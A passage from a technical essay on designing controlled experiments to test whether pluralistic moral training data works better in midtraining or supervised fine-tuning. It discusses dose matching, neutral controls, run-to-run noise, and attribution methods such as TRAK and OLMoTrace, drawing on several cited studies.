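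*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tries to preserve steerability by making it part of post-training. It first compares pretrained and post-trained models from three families and finds that current post-training can make models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt, covering the range of valid answers and matching a target distribution. Pretrained models are better at all three but don't follow instructions well, so neither kind is ideal for a developer who wants to supply values in the prompt.

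The method's training data, Spectrum Suite, draws on more than 40 data sets. In a typical task, the prompt shows a few of one person's answers and the model must predict that person's next answer. Since the right answer changes with the person, a model can't do well by always giving one default answer. According to *Spectrum Tuning*, the method improves on both pretrained and conventionally post-trained models, and is the first to match the distribution of human answers better than pretrained models do.

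The same format would suit survey data on moral views. A training example could list what one Indonesian respondent said about divorce, alcohol and bribery, and the model would learn to predict that person's answer on gambling. The next example could come from a neighbour who disagrees. This would keep the links between each person's opinions, which are lost when a developer turns each survey question into a separate training example.

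## Separating the effect of the data from the stage and the method

Suppose a developer adds Indonesian essays about gambling to one copy of a model in midtraining, and Indonesian answers to questions about gambling to another copy in SFT. The second copy ends up closer to Indonesian opinion. This may be because its training data looked like the test, because that data came last in training, or because any SFT on gambling questions would have helped. The developer needs a comparison that rules out these explanations before concluding that moral data belongs in SFT.

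### What changes when the data moves

Moving data from one stage to another changes at least seven things at once. The table uses midtraining and SFT as the example. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

| What changes | Midtraining compared with SFT | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Essays have room for reasons, while answers often give only a verdict | Write both from the same list of claims and reasons |
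| Format | Documents, or questions with answers | Use both formats at both stages |
| Dose | Often millions of tokens, or a few thousand short answers | Match the tokens that count towards the loss, and try several doses |
| Position | Earlier or later in the run | Fix the dose and the length of the run, and move only the data |
| Objective | Loss on every token, or only on the response | Train on the same text under both losses |
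| Learning rate | Each stage has its own schedule | Use one rate at both stages, or try the same range of rates at each |
| Later training | SFT and preference optimisation follow midtraining, but only preference optimisation follows SFT | Use identical later training, and also test after equal amounts of it |

No experiment can hold all seven factors constant, because if midtraining used SFT's conversations, loss and learning rate, and came just before SFT, it would simply be SFT. Which factors to control depends on the purpose of the experiment. A team that only wants to know how to spend its budget can use the format and settings that suit each stage, and hold the content, dose and later training constant. A researcher who wants to know why one stage works better has to vary the other factors one at a time.

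### Choosing the control

The same model without the added data is a poor control, because training on almost anything can move a score. For example, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary language tasks such as summarisation, using one political data set and one control data set for each task. The researchers expected fine-tuning with small adapters to leave the models' political scores unchanged, since it changes so few weights, but it had a significant effect.

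The animal-welfare experiments show the same problem with moral data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that general instruction-tuning raised a base model's score on their animal-welfare test from 10% to between 17% and 20%, probably because the model got better at answering questions. A model trained on conversations about animals scored 40% at first and 52% after 5,000 more examples unrelated to animals. Anyone who compared only the first and last versions of that model would credit the animal data with an improvement that came from the unrelated examples. OpenAI's experiment also suggests this problem, because documents about good AI systems and documents about bad ones raised many of the same scores.

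A matched control needs its own added data, on the same topics but without the moral content. For gambling, for example, these neutral documents could explain how a lottery draws its numbers, what the odds are at roulette and how a casino gets its licence. Each should match a pluralistic document in length, document type and author.

The language model that writes the training documents can also affect the result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write animal-welfare documents from identical templates. Training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Each score comes from a single training run, but the gap of 8 or 9 points is not much smaller than the 11-point gap between their animal-welfare model and its urban-density control. If one model wrote the pluralistic documents and another wrote the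 neutral ones, researchers could not separate the effect of the views from the effect of the writer.

A third set of documents, from a single culture, is needed to test whether the variety of views matters. If documents containing only American arguments about gambling bring the model as close to Indonesian opinion as documents from several cultures do, the model has probably learned to treat gambling as a moral question, and the variety of views added nothing. Comparison with the neutral control can't show this, because both kinds of moral document would bring the model closer to Indonesian opinion than the neutral documents would.

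Comparing the stages of existing models can't replace these controls. If Sahu and colleagues are right that ordinary post-training data contains less cultural content than web text, the amount of cultural content changes along with the stage in nearly every downloadable model.

### Matching the dose

Developers can measure the amount of training data in examples, in tokens, or in tokens that contribute to the loss, and two datasets that match on one measure can differ widely on another. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 conversations. The loss covered every token of the documents, but in the conversations it covered only the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. As a result, the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from 0.19 million.

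Matching the number of tokens would mean increasing the conversations to about 69,000 or cutting the documents to about 90. Either way, the two sets would no longer contain a similar number of different situations. No single count is the correct one to match, so the developer should say which count the experiment holds fixed and, if possible, repeat the experiment holding a different one fixed.

The fix is easier when both data sets belong to the same stage. *DataEvolver* (2026) describes a system that prepares training data automatically. The prepared examples can differ in length from the raw ones, so the researchers cut the raw set until both sets contained 1.5 million tokens. Training on the prepared data still gave a score of 52.1 on one test, against 39.3 for the raw data, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

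The result of a comparison at a single dose can also depend on the dose chosen. *PRISM* (2026), a midtraining study unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, varied the amount of maths and code text given to a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Midtraining tokens | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| 10.5 billion | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| 15.7 billion | 42.1 | 9.0 |
| 26.2 billion | 42.2 | 8.7 |
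| 31.5 billion | 42.4 | 7.6 |

Most of the gain came from the first 10.5 billion tokens, and the code score fell slowly after that. The gain from moral data may well level off at a very different point. If it has levelled off at the chosen dose in midtraining but not in SFT, doubling the dose could reverse the ranking of the two stages. Testing three doses at each stage would show whether that is likely.

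### Position, objective and learning rate

A researcher can test the effect of position alone by keeping the length of the run and the amount of added data fixed and changing when the data appears. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) does this by varying only the data schedule. Each run had 4 billion tokens in total, and the target data, from the domain the model was meant to learn, was limited to 4 million.

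The researchers also converted each result into "effective data", the amount of target data that a standard schedule would need to reach the same loss. A similar conversion would make the results of moral experiments easier to use. A team that writes its own documents would learn more from a finding such as "a million tokens in midtraining have the same effect as three million in SFT" than from a difference of 0.01 in distance from a survey.

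To test the effect of the training objective, the developer can train two models on the same questions and answers, with the loss on every token for one and on only the answers for the other. For preference data, the developer can compare SFT on the preferred responses with DPO on the full pairs, as Agarwal and colleagues did with PLURAL. This comparison doesn't fully separate the method from the data, because only the DPO model is trained on the rejected responses.

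Learning rates are easy to overlook because developers often inherit them. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, gave three preference algorithms the same pairs but not the same learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared schedules by testing models before and after SFT, including 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. Models did better after SFT if their learning rate had not fallen during pretraining. A team that gives its treated model an extra stretch of midtraining, with a falling learning rate, therefore has to give the control the same stretch.

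*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* includes a control model that continued training on ordinary web text for as many tokens as the other models trained on code, maths or instructions, with every other setting the same. This isolates the effect of changing the mixture. The same control would not be enough to isolate the effect of moral content, because essays about gambling, for example, differ from ordinary web text in topic as well as in moral content.

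### Crossing content with stage

With these controls in place, the developer starts every run from the same base model and prepares three data sets on the same topics, one pluralistic, one single-culture and one neutral.

1. For the midtraining runs, add one of the three sets to the midtraining mixture, then run SFT and preference optimisation without it.
2. For the SFT runs, use a midtraining mixture of the same size with no added set, add one of the three sets to the SFT data, then run the same preference optimisation.
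3. Test every model after each stage, and again after identical fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as code.

This gives six combinations of content and stage, or cells. Adding pretraining as a third stage makes nine. The data effect at stage s is

D(s) = score with pluralistic data at s − score with neutral data at s

Replacing the neutral score with the single-culture score gives the part of the effect that comes from including several cultures.

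The last test is included because the two sets of models have had different amounts of training since they saw the moral data. If the midtraining effect is smaller at the end of training, it may have been small from the start, or SFT may have weakened it. Testing after each stage distinguishes these explanations.

Here is an invented result, measured as the distance from human answers, so lower is better.

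| Stage | Neutral data | Pluralistic data | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| SFT | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The model with pluralistic SFT data has the best final score, so a developer choosing one of these four models to release should choose that one. But SFT on *neutral* gambling questions already reaches 0.25, perhaps because it gives the model practice with the format of the test. The pluralistic content itself improves the score slightly more in midtraining (by 0.06) than in SFT (by 0.05).

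Before anyone moves their data to midtraining, they should ask how much the scores vary by chance. Two runs with identical data still differ, because a random seed determines things like the order of the examples. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.02 and each cell has four runs. The average for a cell then has a standard error of 0.02/√4 = 0.01. The comparison between stages involves four cells, so its standard error is

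√(0.01² + 0.01² + 0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.02

The two data effects, 0.06 and 0.05, each involve only two cells and have a standard error of 0.014. Both are more than three standard errors from zero, so this experiment would show that the pluralistic data works at both stages. The effects differ by 0.01, which is half the standard error of the difference and too small to show at which stage the data works better.

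Bringing the standard error down to 0.005 takes 64 runs per cell, or 256 in total. If the true difference is 0.01, the experiment then has only about an even chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 126 runs per cell. If one of the stages were pretraining, 64 runs in each of its two cells would cost about $4.5 million, based on Tice and colleagues' estimate of $35,000 per model.

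### Getting by with fewer runs

Fewer runs are needed if each treated run is paired with a control that uses the same seed and the same order for all the ordinary data. Some of the chance variation then affects both runs and cancels out when they are compared. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.75, 16 pairs at each stage give as precise an estimate as 64 pairs of independent runs. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but a few pilot pairs would give a rough estimate.

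The developer can also add data at both stages of every run. One group of models gets pluralistic documents in midtraining and neutral answers in SFT, another gets neutral documents and pluralistic answers, and the control gets neutral data at both stages. Both data effects are measured against the same control, so the control cancels when the developer subtracts one effect from the other. Comparing the stages therefore requires only the first two groups. A standard error of 0.005 then needs 32 runs in each group, or 64 in total instead of 256.

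This design needs fewer runs, but the neutral answers in SFT could weaken what the model learned from pluralistic documents in midtraining. The test is also somewhat artificial for a developer who would never add neutral gambling questions to a real SFT set. It may still be the better choice for a team that can do dozens of runs but not hundreds.

It makes sense for most teams not to try to detect small differences. With four runs per cell, the experiment could fairly reliably detect a difference of 0.06 between the two data effects. If the difference is much smaller than that, cost and convenience are better grounds for choosing a stage.

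### Noise in the corpus and in the test

Repeating a run with a new seed captures only part of the chance variation. The documents are themselves a sample of what the developer could have written or collected. One batch of 3,000 essays may happen to include a few that are unusually persuasive, and every run on that batch benefits from them. With c independently sampled corpora and r runs on each, the standard error of a cell's average is

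√(σ_corpus²/c + σ_seed²/(c × r))

Here σ_corpus is the standard deviation between corpora and σ_seed the standard deviation between seeds. If both are 0.02, four runs on one corpus give a standard error of 0.022, while one run on each of four corpora gives 0.014. Both designs use four runs, so it makes sense to draw a fresh sample of documents for each run. With only one corpus, the developer can't estimate σ_corpus, and error bars based on seeds alone will be too small.

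Error bars based on repeated testing are smaller still. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran their test 30 times on each model, which gave a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That standard error shows how precisely they measured each model's score, but not how much the score would vary if they repeated the training.

The scoring method can matter more than the data, the stage or the training method. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed only in the last part of their pretraining data. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the models' ranking depended on whether agreement was scored by the probability of the answer as plain text, its probability in chat format or the answer the model wrote in a chat. Tests of other values showed no consistent pattern. The researchers concluded that the data had not caused a broad change in values,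 although they found a difference in refusals that held up under two ways of detecting refusals.

A cultural experiment had a similar problem in September 2026. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, is running a project in which organisations in several countries train models together. Its *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered values surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The open-ended test may have been too noisy to detect a small change. But a team that had used only the survey would have reported a success, so the crossed design needs both kinds of test in every cell.

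### How close published studies come

The closest study to this design concerns cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They started with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases had moved in different directions after their original instruction-tuning. On a test of whether the believability of a conclusion distorts judgements of valid arguments, OLMo's score had changed from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50, where a positive score means the expected human bias.

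The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own instruction set and on the other model's, with three seeds for each of the four combinations, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data caused the biases. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had already fine-tuned, with one version of each trained on the Tulu-2 instruction set and another on ShareGPT.

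Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their experiment shows that the starting model matters more than the instruction data they swapped, but it can't show that the pretraining text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same architecture on two corpora, which the researchers considered too costly. The result might also be different for instruction data chosen to change the biases, as a developer's moral data would be.

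Other studies have some of the controls and lack others.

| Study | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Identical post-training for every starting time | Adding documents throughout used about ten times the dose of adding them late |
| Sam and colleagues | The same kinds of safety data at each starting time | An earlier start also means a larger dose |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | The same reflections in pretraining and midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | No pluralistic content, and no comparison with SFT as the place for the data |
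| OpenAI | Documents with opposite content, and identical later training | Only one stage |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | A matched control on urban density | Documents had 27 times the dose of conversations |
| Bhatia and colleagues | The same preference pairs for three algorithms | Unequal learning rates |
| Sencar and colleagues | One post-training pipeline, with and without expert data | No neutral examples as a control, and no run with expert pairs alone |

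*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to a clean test of timing, and OpenAI's experiment has the best control for content. Combining the two would already be a large improvement. Such a study would add documents with opposite or neutral content at two stages, in equal doses, and follow them with the same later training. None of these studies uses this design with enough runs to estimate the noise.

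### Tracing values back to the training text

All this training is expensive, so some researchers start with a finished model and look for the training text behind its answers. The two main approaches are to estimate how much each training example influenced an answer and to search the corpus for text that matches the answer.

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) used the influence approach on small multilingual mT5 models. They fine-tuned the models on sentences from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia and news articles. The first three sources had the same sentences in several languages, so the researchers could change the language while keeping the meaning. They tested the models with 237 fill-in-the-blank questions based on the World Values Survey, in 13 languages. A typical question was whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work.

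Wikipedia text is a rough neutral control. Fine-tuning the smallest model on 2,000 Wikipedia sentences changed about 21% of its answers, on average across four fine-tuning languages (Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian) and all 13 test languages. The same number of sentences from the Bible or the Quran changed about 23%, so most of the changes would have happened without any religious content. Using five times as many Bible sentences raised the figure to 28%, which means the amount of text mattered more than its source.

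A count of changed answers doesn't measure the direction of the change. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia and on the Quran could each change a fifth of the answers, but in opposite directions. Choenni and colleagues found that the fine-tuning language and the data source sometimes affected the direction, but the models' answers remained poorly correlated with those of real people.

For each changed answer, the researchers listed the 100 most influential training sentences using TRAK, which estimates a sentence's influence from how it shifts the model's weights. When fine-tuning in different languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. If meaning had driven the change, a Bible verse that was influential in Korean should also have been influential in Russian.

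That overlap is close to what chance would produce. Two random lists of 100 sentences share about 1% of their entries when drawn from a set of 10,000, and about 5% when drawn from a set of 2,000. Within one fine-tuning language, by contrast, the same sentences often influenced answers in several test languages, with an overlap of up to 62% for Russian. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the changes. Alternatively, TRAK's rankings may be too noisy to find the sentences that matter, since any ranking method will produce a top 100, whether or not those sentences had much effect. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a second seed, but they checked only how much each fine-tuning language contributed, not whether the same sentences ranked highest.

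*One Model, Many Morals* is the main example of the matching approach. It used OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a search tool that finds passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in its training data. Of the documents retrieved for OLMo-2-32B's English answers to moral questions, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training.

The first figure sounds like strong evidence that moral answers come from pretraining, until one looks at the size of each corpus.

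| Stage | Tokens | Share of all documents | Share of retrieved documents | Retrieved share relative to corpus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,575 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 0.99 |
| Midtraining | 34 billion | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| Post-training | 1.6 billion | 0.05% | 2.8% | about 50 |

A random sample of documents would be 97.4% pretraining data, a slightly higher share than in the search results. Post-training data appeared in the results about 50 times as often as it would by chance, or about 80 times if we count tokens instead of documents.

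It would also be wrong to conclude from this that post-training is 50 times as important, because post-training examples contain a lot of step-by-step reasoning and structured output, and the test asked for both. *One Model, Many Morals* itself makes this point. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% was in its decisions. Some matches were phrases the model repeated from the question, or fixed wording such as "Step 1". The matches covered only about 3% of what the model wrote, and they were no more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

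The tool's search also favours the largest corpus. For each phrase, it keeps at most ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. If a phrase about fairness appears on 50,000 web pages and in 20 SFT examples, the ten will almost certainly all be web pages, even if the SFT examples taught the model when to use the phrase. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, this kind of search would probably have returned mostly midtraining documents, even though a few fine-tuning examples outweighed them.

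Retrieval share measures where similar text is, not the text's causal effect, which is the difference that removing or adding it would make. To measure that effect, a researcher could delete the retrieved documents from one copy of the corpus and an equal number of random documents from another, then train a model on each copy. This again requires repeated pretraining, so a check that takes less compute is to add the text instead.

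*Small edits, large models* (2026) studies how animal advocates' edits to Wikipedia affect language models. An attribution method had linked the models' handling of animal welfare to text on that subject. To check this link, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on animal-welfare content and another on control content, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

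| Model | Animal-welfare text | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on animal-welfare content | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on control content | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model improved on its own kind of text and got slightly worse on the other, so the improvement depended on the content of the data and not just on fine-tuning. The researchers take this as confirmation that the attribution method had detected something real. But perplexity only measures how well a model predicts such text. To find out whether the models' values had changed, the researchers would have to ask both for advice that affects an animal's welfare, such as how to get rid of mice, and compare the answers.
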